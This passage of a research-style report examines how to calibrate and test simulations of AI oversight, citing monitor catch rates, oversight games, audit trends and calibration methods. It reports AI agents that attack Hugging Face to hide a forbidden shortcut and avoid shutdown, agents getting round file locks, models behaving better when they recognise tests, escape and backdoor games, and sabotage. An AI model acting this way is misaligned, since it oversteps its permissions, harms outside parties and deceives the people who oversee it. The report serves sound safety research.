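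OpenAI tested the monitor it used on GPT-5.5 against real cases. When the monitor repeatedly graded 21 internal transcripts that staff had graded 3, it gave a 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline cases, it did so 69% of the time. OpenAI then removed each category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to test it on kinds its instructions didn't mention. Fewer than half of the serious cases still reached grade 3, although 95% reached at least grade 2. Human reviewers mainly read cases graded 3 or 4, so they could miss most cases of an unfamiliar kind. A simulation of future AI systems would need to use the lower rate for unfamiliar misbehaviour, because new systems are likely to misbehave in new ways. Even that rate may be too high, since these tests include only misbehaviour that somebody had already found.

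### Catch rates from games between models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker AI models oversee stronger ones in games, then used the results to calculate whether oversight could work over several steps. In each game, a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". The researchers had many language models play both roles and gave each model a separate Elo rating, the system used in chess, for each role. A Guard with rating *G* beats a Houdini with rating *H* with probability

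1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

They then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, taken from a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbots. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when further ability no longer helps. They could use the fitted lines to estimate the result for a gap in ability they had not tested.

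In the final calculation, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one, and every step has to succeed. Suppose the final model is 400 points more able than the first overseer, and skill in both roles rises point for point with ability. If Guards and Houdinis of equal ability are evenly matched, direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time. With one intermediate model, each step succeeds 24% of the time, but both succeed only 6% of the time. If the game gives Guards a 400-point advantage at equal ability, direct oversight succeeds 50% of the time. One intermediate model raises this to 58%, but three lower it to 52% because there are more steps that can fail.

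The latest version gives these success rates for a gap of 400 points in general ability:

| Game | The Guard's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out through discussion which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw that the Houdini has put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

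The oversight model's results would depend heavily on which game is used to set *d*, the chance that reviewers catch misbehaviour they inspect. With 1,000 agents, the model gives an uncooperative share of about 12% using the figure from Debate, and between 74% and 82% using those from the other three games.

None of these figures can be used directly as *d*. In Backdoor Code, the Guard also wins if the Houdini fails to write a working backdoor. Engels and colleagues found that more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better. The win rate therefore depends on the Houdini's coding ability as well as the Guard's skill. The backdoors were also simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people. In Wargames, a language model narrates the story and decides whether the AI has escaped, so the game tests who writes the more persuasive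 plan. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. Mafia players also know that somebody is lying, which a code reviewer usually has no reason to suspect.

The method would apply to a workplace better than the numbers would. Researchers could replace the games with samples of a company's own review work, plant faults of known difficulty in them, and measure how the catch rate changes as the AI that writes the code gets stronger.

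### Different models that fit the same measurement

Even if a company with 1,000 agents knew its true uncooperative share, 3.1%, and its removal rate, *c* = 0.08, it couldn't tell from these two numbers whether its agents copy one another. The original oversight model, with β = 0.05 and λ = 0.001, gives a share of 3.1%. So does a model with no copying (β = 0) and a leakage rate of λ = 0.00254, since 0.00254/(0.00254 + 0.08) = 3.1%. Modellers use the term equifinality when different models or parameter values fit the same data equally well.

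Many pairs of values fit the original measurement, but each gives a different forecast when conditions change. One such change is the company doubling its number of agents without adding inspections, which halves *c* to 0.04.

| Copying, β | Leakage, λ | Share when *c* = 0.08 | Share when *c* = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00254 | 3.1% | 6% |
| 0.03 | 0.00161 | 3.1% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 3.1% | 26% |
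| 0.08254 | 0 | 3.1% | 52% |

The company could tell these models apart by isolating some cooperative agents from their uncooperative peers and counting how many become uncooperative. If it isolated 1,000 agents for 20 steps and then audited all of them thoroughly, about 50 would have turned in the model without copying and about 20 in the original model. It could also reduce inspections in one closed-off part of the business and measure how far the share rises there, although that would mean deliberately allowing more misbehaviour. Measuring the share again under the same conditions would not distinguish the models, however accurate the measurement.

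The company's existing records might provide weak evidence of whether agents copy each other, because copying makes the number of uncooperative agents fluctuate more. The standard deviation is about 8 in the original model and about 5.5 in the model without copying. But faults that affect many agents at once would also increase the fluctuations, so isolating agents would be a more convincing test.

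### Keeping every set of values that fits

A modeller who searches for the single best fit might report any row of that table. Approximate Bayesian computation instead keeps every set of parameter values that fits well enough. The modeller draws values at random from plausible ranges set beforehand, runs the simulation, and compares a summary of the output with the data. The modeller keeps the values if the two are close and discards them otherwise. After many draws, the remaining values show how much the data has narrowed the possibilities.

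*Bayesian calibration of differentiable agent-based models* (2023) expresses this as

P(θ | data) ∝ P(simulated output is close to data | θ) × P(θ),

where θ is a set of parameter values and P(θ) is how plausible the modeller considered it beforehand. The method suits agent-based models because nobody needs a formula for the first term on the right. Running the simulation many times and counting the matches estimates it.

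For the oversight model, a modeller might keep every pair of β and λ that gives a share between 2.6% and 3.6% with 1,000 agents. The forecasts for 2,000 agents would then range from about 5% to 52%. This range reflects what the measurement supports better than a single figure of 26% does.

The main drawback is the number of runs. *Automatic Calibration of Dynamic and Heterogeneous Parameters in Agent-based Model* (2019) reports that a large agent-based simulation can need tens of thousands, which is too many for most language-model simulations. *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching* (2025) reduces the work for an epidemic model by first ruling out large regions of parameter values that clearly don't fit and then replacing the simulation with a fast statistical approximation. Adding detail to a model makes the problem worse. *Small increases in agent-based model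 complexity can result in large increases* (2018) argues that even a slightly more complex model can require much more data.

A second kind of measurement can help more than extra runs. If the company's isolation test showed leakage of 0.0008 to 0.0012 per step, the modeller could also discard every pair with leakage outside that range. That would rule out the model with no copying and leave forecasts of about 12% to 37% for 2,000 agents.

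## Testing a simulation's predictions against later evidence

After calibration, the oversight model's forecasts range from 12% to 37% of agents eventually being uncooperative if the company doubles them from 1,000 to 2,000 without adding inspections. The company could double its agents and observe the result, but this would test the model only if the modeller had settled several things beforehand.

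### What a fair test needs

The modeller has to fix the model and its parameter values before seeing the later evidence, because anyone who can still adjust β afterwards can match almost any result. The prediction also needs a date and a range, such as "between 12% and 37% after 300 steps". Without a date, a prediction like "the uncooperative share will rise" can never fail, because the company can always wait longer. The evidence also has to be new. Several pairs of values for copying and leakage already reproduce the company's present share of 3.1%, so matching that figure again would not test the model.

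The forecast should also beat a simple baseline. One baseline is that the share stays at 3.1%. Another is that halving the chance of inspection doubles the share, to about 6%. Suppose an audit after 300 steps finds 20%. The original model's forecast of 26% is then off by 6 percentage points, the doubling rule by about 14 and the no-change baseline by about 17. If the audit instead finds 7%, the doubling rule is closest, and the share falls outside the modeller's range.

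Finally, the modeller has to choose a scoring rule in advance. Otherwise they may be tempted to pick whichever measure makes the model look best. The size of the error works for a forecast like this one. For a forecast that gives a probability, a common choice is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Over many forecasts, people score best by stating the probabilities they believe.

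### Matching several patterns at once

A modeller who can't wait for new evidence can learn more from existing records by checking whether the model reproduces several patterns in them at once. Volker Grimm and other ecologists call this pattern-oriented modelling. Many wrong models can reproduce one pattern, but fewer can reproduce several, especially if the patterns concern different things, such as individuals, groups and changes over time.

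In the oversight model, copying doesn't change the average number of uncooperative agents, but it makes the number fluctuate more. It also slows the company's recovery from a shock. If a faulty update suddenly makes 20 more agents uncooperative, half of the excess disappears in about 20 steps with copying and about 8 without. Larger fluctuations and slower recovery could each have another cause, but a model without copying would need a separate explanation for each.

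Matching more patterns doesn't help if the modeller adds a new parameter for each one. A more convincing test is to leave some patterns out of the fitting and check afterwards whether the model reproduces them. This is still a weaker test than a forecast, because the modeller usually knows the whole record while building the model.

### Newer audits, higher scores

EleutherAI lists several predictions of its simulation and claims support for one, which it labels a "postdiction" because the evidence already existed. According to this prediction, newer audits should find more misbehaviour in an unchanged AI model as auditing methods improve. Anthropic's successive system cards include new scores for some of the same AI models from newer versions of the Petri audit, and EleutherAI reports that these scores tend to rise.

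EleutherAI had two AI systems read the scores off bar charts. Their readings agreed closely, but EleutherAI puts the uncertainty at 0.1 to 0.2 points, and both systems could have made the same mistake. Small rises are therefore weak evidence that the scores really increased.

The larger difficulty is that the audits changed in more than one way. Each card used a different judge, the AI model that scores the transcripts, and a stricter judge would raise scores even if the audit found no more misbehaviour. New scenarios could also raise scores by provoking behaviour that the audited model never showed in ordinary use. Both explanations fit the charts as well as EleutherAI's does.

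Anthropic could separate the possible causes of a changed score by changing one part of the audit at a time. Suppose an old AI model scores 1.5 in the old audit and 1.9 in the new one. Anthropic could have the new judge score the old transcripts. If it also gives them 1.9, the judge explains the whole rise, but if it gives them 1.5, the rise comes from the new scenarios or from the way the auditor runs them. Someone would then have to check whether those scenarios resemble the model's real work, and whether people agree that the newly flagged behaviour is bad.

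Even a clean result would add little support to the forecast that the uncooperative share will reach 25%. If auditing is improving, newer audits would be expected to find more misbehaviour even if none passes from one AI generation to the next. System cards that Anthropic published after EleutherAI's post could provide new data, but if scores rose again, the same explanations would remain possible unless the company also rescored the old transcripts.

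### Predictions that could still fail

EleutherAI makes four further predictions, without dates or numerical ranges. The evidence in the right-hand column would count against each of them.

| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| On the kinds of work an old AI model really did, newer audits will eventually stop finding more misbehaviour | Each new audit keeps finding as much extra misbehaviour as the last |
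| Audits miss the most when leading AI models do tasks they have only just become able to do | Later audits find no more missed misbehaviour there than in older, easier tasks |
| A sudden jump in uncooperative labour produces a visible hump in observed misbehaviour | A later audit uncovers a sudden jump that left no hump |
| With no change in policy, observed misbehaviour will bend upwards | It stays flat or falls as AI labour overtakes human labour |

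The first prediction could also help estimate how much misbehaviour an audit missed. Suppose successive audits of one old AI model find misbehaviour in 2.5%, 3.8%, 4.6%, 4.9% and 5% of its tasks. The levelling-off suggests a true rate of about 5%, which would mean that the first audit caught about half of the misbehaviour. EleutherAI therefore wants developers to preserve old AI models, old audits and samples of the models' work. But rates could also level off because auditors had run out of ideas, so EleutherAI adds the condition that the latest audits must still be finding new kinds of misbehaviour in newer systems. It also concedes that rates might level off too slowly to help with policy.

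The hump in the observed rate occurs because, in the model, new uncooperative labour has to operate for a while before it can develop ways to hide. If the true share jumps from 5% to 50% while monitors notice only 10% of misbehaviour, the observed rate rises from 0.5% to 5% before evasion can lower it.

The upward bend is the most useful prediction, because it depends on self-propagation, the part of the model that critics doubt most. The table below shows the size of the bend, calculated from EleutherAI's equations for the central case. The declining trend is the lower end of EleutherAI's range for the current trend, which it takes from OpenAI's deception rates.

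| Forecast of observed misbehaviour | When AI labour equals human labour | When AI labour is ten times human labour |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Declining trend continues | About 1.8% | About 1.1% |
| EleutherAI's central case | About 3% | About 4.6% |

When AI labour equals human labour, the central case differs from a forecast of no change by only half a percentage point. Published audits differ from one another by far more than that, so a test at that point would need to use the same audit on the same kind of work throughout. The forecasts are much easier to tell apart when AI labour is ten times human labour, but that comes more than a year later. Developers are likely to change their monitoring in the meantime, so the condition "no change in policy" could be used to excuse a failed prediction. EleutherAI would have to specify in advance how much extra monitoring would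 void the test.

### What a reading at parity can reveal

EleutherAI also asked whether developers could predict the outcome from observed misbehaviour alone. Of its sampled worlds, 35% end well, with an uncooperative share below 10%. That proportion is 60% among worlds where observed misbehaviour at parity is no higher than today's 2.5%, and 29% among worlds where it is higher.

These figures average 35% only if about one world in five has the lower reading. In that case, about two-thirds of the worlds that end well would still show more misbehaviour at parity than today, and about one in eight of those that end badly would show no increase. A forecaster who says 35% in every world gets an average Brier score of 0.228, and one who uses the reading gets 0.213, which is about 7% better. Waiting until AI labour is five times human labour moves the probabilities further apart, to 79% and 22%,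 and raises the improvement to about 25%. At EleutherAI's central doubling time, that takes almost another year.

The observed rate carries some information because evasion takes time to build up and at first adds little to the difficulty that growing complexity already causes. A rise in the true share therefore usually appears in the observed rate as a smaller rise.

However, a good record can't show that things are going well. For every sampled path that ends well, EleutherAI found one that ends badly, and the observed misbehaviour rates of the two never differ by more than two percentage points. That margin is wide compared with a rate of 2.5%, so very accurate measurement might distinguish some of these pairs. But worlds with different observability can have the same observed rate, and telling them apart requires measuring observability separately.

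Evidence of misbehaviour is more conclusive than evidence of good behaviour. If developers observe misbehaviour in 20% of AI work, the true share must be at least 20%. By parity, about a third of the sampled paths differ by more than one percentage point from every path that ends well.

These odds all describe EleutherAI's sampled worlds and depend on the ranges it chose. There will be only one real outcome to compare them with, and a good outcome after a high reading would not refute odds of 29%. Researchers could test the model's components more often, for instance by checking whether evasion lags behind misbehaviour.

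### Forecasting an attack from peacetime behaviour

Researchers can run repeated tests on a much smaller system. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) had twelve language-model agents act as security analysts and predicted how far a hostile minority would sway them. All the agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model.

In each run, every agent sees the same security alert and chooses whether to escalate it for human review or dismiss it. Each round has twelve random pairings, and neither agent in a pair sees the other's current choice. Under the instructions, an agent gains 100 points if it matches its partner and loses 50 if it doesn't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. After 15 rounds without adversaries, the researchers replace some agents with adversaries that always dismiss the alert.

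Magistrali and Shani calibrated their model on the 15 peaceful rounds of twelve runs. They recorded how likely an agent was to dismiss the alert when its memory held 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 dismissals by partners, and called the resulting response curve *g*(*d*). In a group of 12 with *k* adversaries, if honest agents dismiss with probability *m*, the chance that an encounter shows an agent a dismissal is approximately

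φ = ((12 − *k*)*m* + *k*)/12.

If four adversaries join and honest agents dismiss 65% of the time, φ is about 77%. Treating the five memories as independent draws gives the chance of each value of *d*, and averaging *g*(*d*) over those chances gives a new dismissal rate:

*m* = Σ C(5, *d*) φ^*d* (1 − φ)^(5−*d*) *g*(*d*), summed from *d* = 0 to 5.

C(5, *d*) is the number of ways to place *d* dismissals among five memories. The forecast is the value of *m* that, when put into the equation, comes out unchanged. The equation models average behavior in a language-model simulation, so the "real system" it predicts is itself simulated.

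The researchers recorded their forecasts and their scoring rule in the project's archive before the test runs, though not with an outside registry. They had used attacks with one, three and six adversaries to choose the type of model, so the new tests fell between cases they had already seen.

| Adversaries among 12 agents | Forecast dismissal rate of honest agents | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
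| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The scoring rule was lenient, since a forecast passed if it came within five percentage points. Magistrali and Shani point out that guessing 65% every time would also have passed, with an average error of 2.9 points. Their forecasts had an average error of 0.6 points. Assuming no change from peacetime would have given an error of 11 points, and interpolating between the attacks they had already seen would have given 1.6 to 1.8. On these three tests, the model clearly predicted better than the simpler methods.

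The agreement probably overstates the method's accuracy. Magistrali and Shani later found that two errors had partly cancelled out. Given the dismissals they remembered, agents dismissed more often than the curve implied, but they remembered fewer dismissals than the model assumed. When the researchers repeated the test with four adversaries, using new runs and a slightly different way of averaging, the measured rate was 63.3% instead of 65.8%. That difference is three times the largest error in the table above.

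### Groups of 24 and 48

The same peacetime curve, calibrated on groups of twelve, also gave forecasts for larger groups. This time the formula excluded each agent from its own pool of partners, which slightly raises the forecast for twelve agents.

| Agents | Adversaries | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 66.3% | 63.3% |
| 24 | 8 | 65.8% | 63.3% |
| 48 | 16 | 65.6% | 62.6% |
| 12 | 6 | 71.7% | 68.8% |
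| 24 | 12 | 71.0% | 68.1% |
| 48 | 24 | 70.7% | 67.4% |

Every forecast again came within five points, and every one was too high. The researchers had also calculated narrower ranges that were supposed to contain 95% of results. Measured rates fell below these ranges in 8 of 12 conditions, including all four attacks on the larger groups, so the ranges greatly understated the uncertainty in the forecasts.

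The larger groups are also an easier test than they look, because adversaries make up a third or a half of each, as in the groups of twelve. Assuming that the rate measured in an attack on twelve agents also held for 24 and 48 would have given an average error of 0.7 points, compared with 2.9 for the forecasts. The forecasts, however, have the advantage of not needing data from an attack.

A fairer comparison uses only peacetime data. After seeing the results, Magistrali and Shani replaced their curve with a straight line fitted to the same logs. The table gives average errors in percentage points. The ten later tests include groups without adversaries.

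| Method | First three tests | Ten later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Response curve | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Straight line | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| No change from peacetime | 11.0 | 8.0 |

Peacetime behaviour clearly helps to predict the response to an attack, but the more detailed curve isn't reliably better than the line.

The method did much worse in some other situations. For a second, similar alert, it forecast that agents would dismiss the alert 43% of the time in the last three rounds of a short attack and 48% in those of a long one, but the actual rates were 58% and 60%. Agents facing that alert had rarely seen many dismissals when there was no attack. Only 11 of the recorded decisions came from an agent that remembered five dismissals, so the curve was based on little data in the range that matters during an attack. A company that calibrates on uneventful months would have the same shortage of data.

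In another test, an explicit rule forbade agents from dismissing the alert. The predicted dismissal rate was about 1%, and the measured rate was 4.9% when adversaries gave persuasive reasons for dismissing it. This counts as a success under the five-point rule, although the agents dismissed the alert nearly five times as often as predicted. Serious misbehaviour tends to be rare, so predictions of it should be scored by the size of the error relative to the rate.

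The researchers also predicted that agents would return to their old behaviour once honest agents replaced the adversaries. The agents did so on the main alert, whether the attack had lasted five rounds or thirty. This contrasts with the lock-in that *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* found, and is closer to how the oversight model behaves. The researchers also screened language models from the Qwen, Gemma and Phi families, but those models' answers varied too little to support a similar forecast, so nobody yet knows how far the result extends beyond Llama.

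### A real attack, modelled afterwards

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

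In *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, Graber (2026) modeled the incident from METR's published timeline of individual agents. The timeline covers 1,206 agents and records when 684 of them started attacking. From the afternoon of 9 July to the evening of 10 July, about 22% of the agents then on the board were attacking. On 11 July the share rose to about 92%, and 100 agents joined in the busiest hour.

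A mean-field game is an average-level model in which each actor chooses its best action given what the whole population is doing, and those choices together produce the population's behaviour. It assumes much more calculation than the imitation models of regulators do. In Graber's game, the agents have obtained answers by a forbidden shortcut and must decide whether and when to attack. An attack may let them hide the shortcut, but they think it might also get them shut down. At a given moment, attacking is worthwhile if

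π(ψ + ε*aM*) > (1 − π)η.

Here π is the agents' belief that the scorer checks how they got their answers, η is their perceived risk of being shut down, and ψ is the rate at which a lone attacker can cover its own tracks. The term ε*aM* is the value an agent places on helping all the others cover theirs, which grows with *M*, the share of all agents that are on the board. With ψ = 1, η = 0.5 and no concern for others, attacking is worthwhile once π exceeds one-third. A stronger belief in checks makes an attack more likely, because agents that expect no check have no reason to cover their tracks.

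Graber wrote all of this after the incident, so none of it is a forecast. But the paper distinguishes several uses of the record that are easy to confuse.

| Part of the record | How Graber used it |
|---|---|
| When agents arrived on the board and when their runs ended | Entered directly as data |
| When agents posted six technical discoveries | Entered directly as data in later versions |
| How many agents attacked, and when | Used to judge thousands of combinations of parameter values |
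| How much running time attackers had left on arrival, compared with other agents | Never used for fitting |

Graber's method is close to pattern-oriented modelling. Graber set tolerances for six features of the record, including the total number of attackers, the long plateau at 22% and the hour of the sharp rise, and kept them the same for every version of the model.

The first version had five adjustable parameters. At its best fit, about 54% of agents attacked, compared with 57% in reality, and the rise came at the right hour. But 309 agents joined in the busiest hour, compared with 100 in reality, and none of the 3,454 parameter combinations that reached a stable solution produced the plateau. Graber compared the model with an S-shaped curve that has three parameters and no theory behind it. The curve's typical error in the cumulative share of attackers was 4.3 percentage points, smaller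 than the model's 5.4.

The running times are the closest thing to a prediction. In the record, attackers typically had 26 hours left to run when they reached the board, and other agents had seven. The model gave 18 and 14. It was roughly right for agents who arrived early, but it reversed the difference for later arrivals: in the model, the longest-running agents stayed out of the attack. Graber reports this failure prominently and attributes it to the way perceived risk in the model keeps growing for as long as an attacker runs.

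Later versions fit much better. When Graber entered the times of the six discoveries and let agents differ in their beliefs, the typical error fell to 2.0 points, less than half the S-curve's. This comparison favors the simulation because the S-curve contains no information about the discoveries. A fairer baseline would be an equally simple curve that steps up after each discovery. Graber also found that no version matched all six features.

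In one of the best versions, the agents don't interact. Each reacts to the public discoveries according to its own belief, and the model still matches five of the six features. Graber concludes that the discoveries and the variation in beliefs improved the fit, but that the agents' influence on one another did not. When many agents receive the same news and respond at different thresholds, they can produce a rush to join an attack that looks like copying, and a modeller could easily have fitted β to it. This doesn't rule out that agents copied one another or followed orders. METR identified a small group of coordinating agents, and Graber suggests checking whether agents that received assignments from them joined earlier or more often than similar agents that didn't. The published timeline doesn't include assignments, so only METR or OpenAI could run that check.

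Freezing the model would not be enough to turn it into a forecast. In the first version, a twentyfold change in π, with a matching change in η, moves the predicted share of attackers only from 54% to 56%, so little can be inferred from the incident about what the agents believed. Graber also shows that the model can't generate the timing of the discoveries, which came from a handful of agents, and nobody would know those times before another incident. A forecaster could at most predict how many agents would respond once a discovery appeared, and could test that prediction in a closed environment by releasing the discovery at a chosen hour.

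## Why real models can behave differently from simulated agents

AI agents may behave differently in real use than in a closed test environment. A simulated agent in the oversight model can't change its behaviour in this way, because its chance of misbehaving, *p*, is the same wherever it is and whoever is watching. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) draws the same contrast for social simulations in general. Modellers can make an agent's rule depend on context, but only if somebody has measured how that context affects behaviour.

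### Company and wording

Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, had language-model agents discuss a contested policy issue over repeated rounds. They assigned each agent a starting side and tracked its stance with a fixed psychometric test. They tested five models without input from peers, and every agent kept its side for 20 rounds. When the agents discussed the issue with each other, GPT-4.1 agents stayed in separate camps, Claude Sonnet 5 agents partially did, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 agents abandoned their camps.

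The researchers call this "alignment drift", meaning drift from an assigned persona. An agent that changes its mind after hearing a good argument may be doing exactly what its developers want. But a modeller who tested these agents one at a time would conclude that their opinions never change, and would be badly wrong about some of them in a group. The wording of a scenario can also change behaviour, since Lindner and colleagues found much less sabotage in more natural scenarios.

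A more detailed simulation could give each AI model its own response to peers and its own *p* for each situation. *MicroVerse* (2026), which studies agents that rewrite their own identity documents, lists some of the comparisons this would require. Running agents with scarce and with abundant resources would separate the effect of pressure from the effect of time. Comparing a sudden shock with a gradual increase in pressure would show whether behavior depends on how conditions changed as well as on what they are now. If it does, the probability used in the simulation would also have to depend on the agent's past conditions.

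The number of trials needed grows quickly as conditions are added. Five situations, four wordings, three kinds of group and two histories make 120 combinations. Measuring a rate of 2% to within about one percentage point takes roughly 750 trials per combination, or about 90,000 in total, and a new AI model would need a new set of trials.

### Awareness of being tested

Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that a model's awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its audit scores can improve while its behaviour in real use stays the same. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI report (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), calls this evaluation gaming and warns that it already threatens the validity of some alignment audits.

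The oversight model can represent this with one more parameter, the share of inspections that an uncooperative agent recognises. The agent behaves well during those inspections. In the company with 1,000 agents, the uncooperative share settles at 3.2% if these agents recognise 2% of inspections and at 5.7% if they recognise 20.6%. Catches would immediately fall by about a fifth if the recognition rate rose from 2% to 20.6%.

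The new parameter is harder to estimate than to add, because the modeller needs to know how often the model misbehaves when it does not suspect a test, and a staged test may not show this. Records of ordinary work and tests that continue real sessions would help. A model's written reasoning gives only a partial count of how often it suspects a test, because it could recognise one without mentioning it.

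### Copies that fail together

Agents that run on the same language model with similar instructions may fail together, whereas the agents in the oversight model do not. For example, Lim and Neo found in 2026 that the models they tested got round the lock on files in 87–94% of sessions.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 such agents. On average, 1% of them meet a locked file each day, and 90% of those get round it. If the agents meet locked files independently, about nine misbehave each day. Suppose instead that one day in 100 an administrator locks a file that all the agents need, and they meet no locked files on the other 99 days. The average is still nine a day, but about 900 agents misbehave on the day of the lock. Reviewers who inspect 200 agents that day and catch 80% of the misbehaviour among them would catch about 144 cases and miss about 756.

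A simulation can include correlated failures by randomly drawing events that affect several agents at once, as well as events that affect only one. If the failures of any two of *N* agents have correlation ρ, the variance of the number that fail is 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ times what it would be if the agents were independent. With 1,000 agents and an average failure rate of 5%, the standard deviation is about 7 agents when ρ is 0, 23 when it is 0.01 and 69 when it is 0.1.

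Estimating the correlation ρ requires testing several copies of the same model in each of many different situations. Adding copies in one situation helps little. At a correlation of 0.1, testing 1,000 copies gives about as much information about the average failure rate as testing ten unrelated agents.

### A new model halfway through

An update can greatly change how often a model deceives. The deception rate of OpenAI's models rose nearly fourfold from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell nearly fivefold with GPT-5.2 Thinking, and all three models came out within five months. In the oversight model, the company with 2,000 agents needs about 100 steps to get halfway to its settled share of 26%, which is also about five months if a step is a working day. A company that kept up with OpenAI's releases would have changed its agents twice by then, so it would never reach the settled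 share.

A modeller can easily make a simulated company replace all its agents on a given date, but choosing the new agents' parameter values is hard. OpenAI's three rates give only two changes to learn from, and a modeller would want dozens, all measured with the same test.

Retraining may also change more than a single rate. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) put language-model agents through repeated rounds of alignment in a simulated New York, where other agents tried to manipulate them. The agents improved at their tasks and at choosing whom to cooperate with, but the gains were limited and fragile, and sustained manipulation still worked. Some failures came from wider drift after a local correction, which a simulation would miss if each retraining simply lowered *p*.

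### The Lucas critique

Behaviour can also change because oversight changes. The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so it seemed that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Lucas objected that a government that tried this would change people's expectations, and therefore the wages they asked for and the prices they set. The relation measured under the old policy might then not hold under the new one.

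An average-level model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) shows how this applies to AI. It tracks τ, the degree of alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1:

change in τ = *T* − τ(*T* + *D*).

*T* is the effort people put into verification, and *D* is the pressure towards drift, which grows as AI work exceeds what people can measure. If both stay constant, alignment settles at *T*/(*T* + *D*). With *T* = 0.3 and *D* = 0.1, that is 75%, and doubling *T* should raise it to 86%. But if AI systems learn to satisfy the new checks without doing the work properly, and *D* doubles too, alignment stays at 75%. The equation could fit the data from before the change perfectly and still fail to predict this.

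Taylor and colleagues identify more than twenty ways oversight could weaken. For example, future systems might store memories in a form people can't read. Some of these changes would happen whatever the overseers did, so the Lucas critique doesn't cover all of them, but a simulation fitted to today's monitoring would still miss them. Their report relies heavily on expert judgement, and modellers can't use it to set how quickly monitoring declines.

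Economists responded to Lucas by trying to model what people want and using that to predict how they would react to a new policy. Graber's mean-field game takes this approach to AI agents, but this requires knowing what the agents value and believe, and the Hugging Face records were not enough to determine that. A more direct method is to vary oversight on purpose. A company could randomly assign teams to inspection rates of 10%, 20% and 40% and measure *p* at each rate. The results would hold only for the AI models and range of inspection rates tested. Magistrali and Shani made their largest forecasting error on an alert for which they had little data from attack-like conditions.

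### The 1,000-interaction figure

Agents may also change without retraining, as their memories build up. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reports that behaviour diverges significantly after about 1,000 interactions. The survey credits this figure to simulations in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026), and describes their model as a diffusion process, in which behaviour wanders randomly from its starting point. Chu treats the figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because real inputs may vary much more or less than simulated ones.

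That caution is too weak, because Lam and colleagues' paper proposes a design for agents' memory and contains no simulation, diffusion model or figure of 1,000 interactions. Unless an earlier version included them, the estimate has no apparent basis.

The paper does contain a theorem about drift in an agent's memory. An agent that repeatedly summarises its notes can distort them, so that a liking for mildly spicy food becomes a love of very spicy food. If each rewriting adds an error of at most ε, then *T* rewritings add at most *T*ε. If the agent corrects its notes against an unaltered log every *n* rewritings, the error stays within about *n*ε. With ε = 0.001, the error after 1,000 rewritings is at most 1, or 0.05 if the agent checks the log every 50. If the errors pointed in random directions, as in diffusion, they would mostly cancel, and the typical total after 1,000 rewritings would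 be about 0.03. Lam and colleagues leave it to others to test whether drift in real agents grows linearly.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports a simulation of drift in behaviour across 847 workflows. It scores stability with an index of 12 measures, using the first 20 interactions of each workflow as a baseline. Detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions. But Rath modelled the agents on the characteristics of GPT-4 and Claude models and generated the labels for correct answers artificially, so this figure reflects the settings of the simulation. The figure also depends on the cut-off for drift. It uses an index of 0.85, whereas the paper's method counts drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows. Much of what the index measures, such as giving longer answers or using tools in a different order, has nothing to do with working against overseers.

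The two numbers give very different leakage rates (λ) for the oversight model. If a step in the model were one interaction, and half of all agents turned uncooperative by accident within 1,000 steps, λ would be about 0.0007 and the share with 1,000 agents would settle at 2.2%. If it took 73 steps instead, λ would be about 0.0095 and the share would settle at 19%. Choosing between them would require giving deployed agents the same tasks at intervals over several months and comparing them with agents restarted from a clean copy.

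### Forecasting the Austrian economy

Some agent-based models can forecast real outcomes. In 2023, Poledna, Miess, Hommes and Rabitsch published a model that represents the Austrian economy at a one-to-one scale. According to the review *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), it did about as well as two standard methods at forecasting data that had not been used to fit it. One method, vector autoregression, predicts each economic series from past values of that series and others. The other uses equations for households and firms that plan ahead. The Austrian model's result was much better than that of CovidSim, which matched recorded deaths poorly.

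Economists took a long time to get that far. The review traces data-driven models to one Bergmann published in 1974, which fitted American statistics for 1967 to 1970. Success is also uneven. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) reports that a recalibrated model had smaller errors than Poledna and colleagues' model in a test on 38 countries. For Austria from 2015 to 2018, one version predicted consumption well, but all the models compared failed to predict investment.

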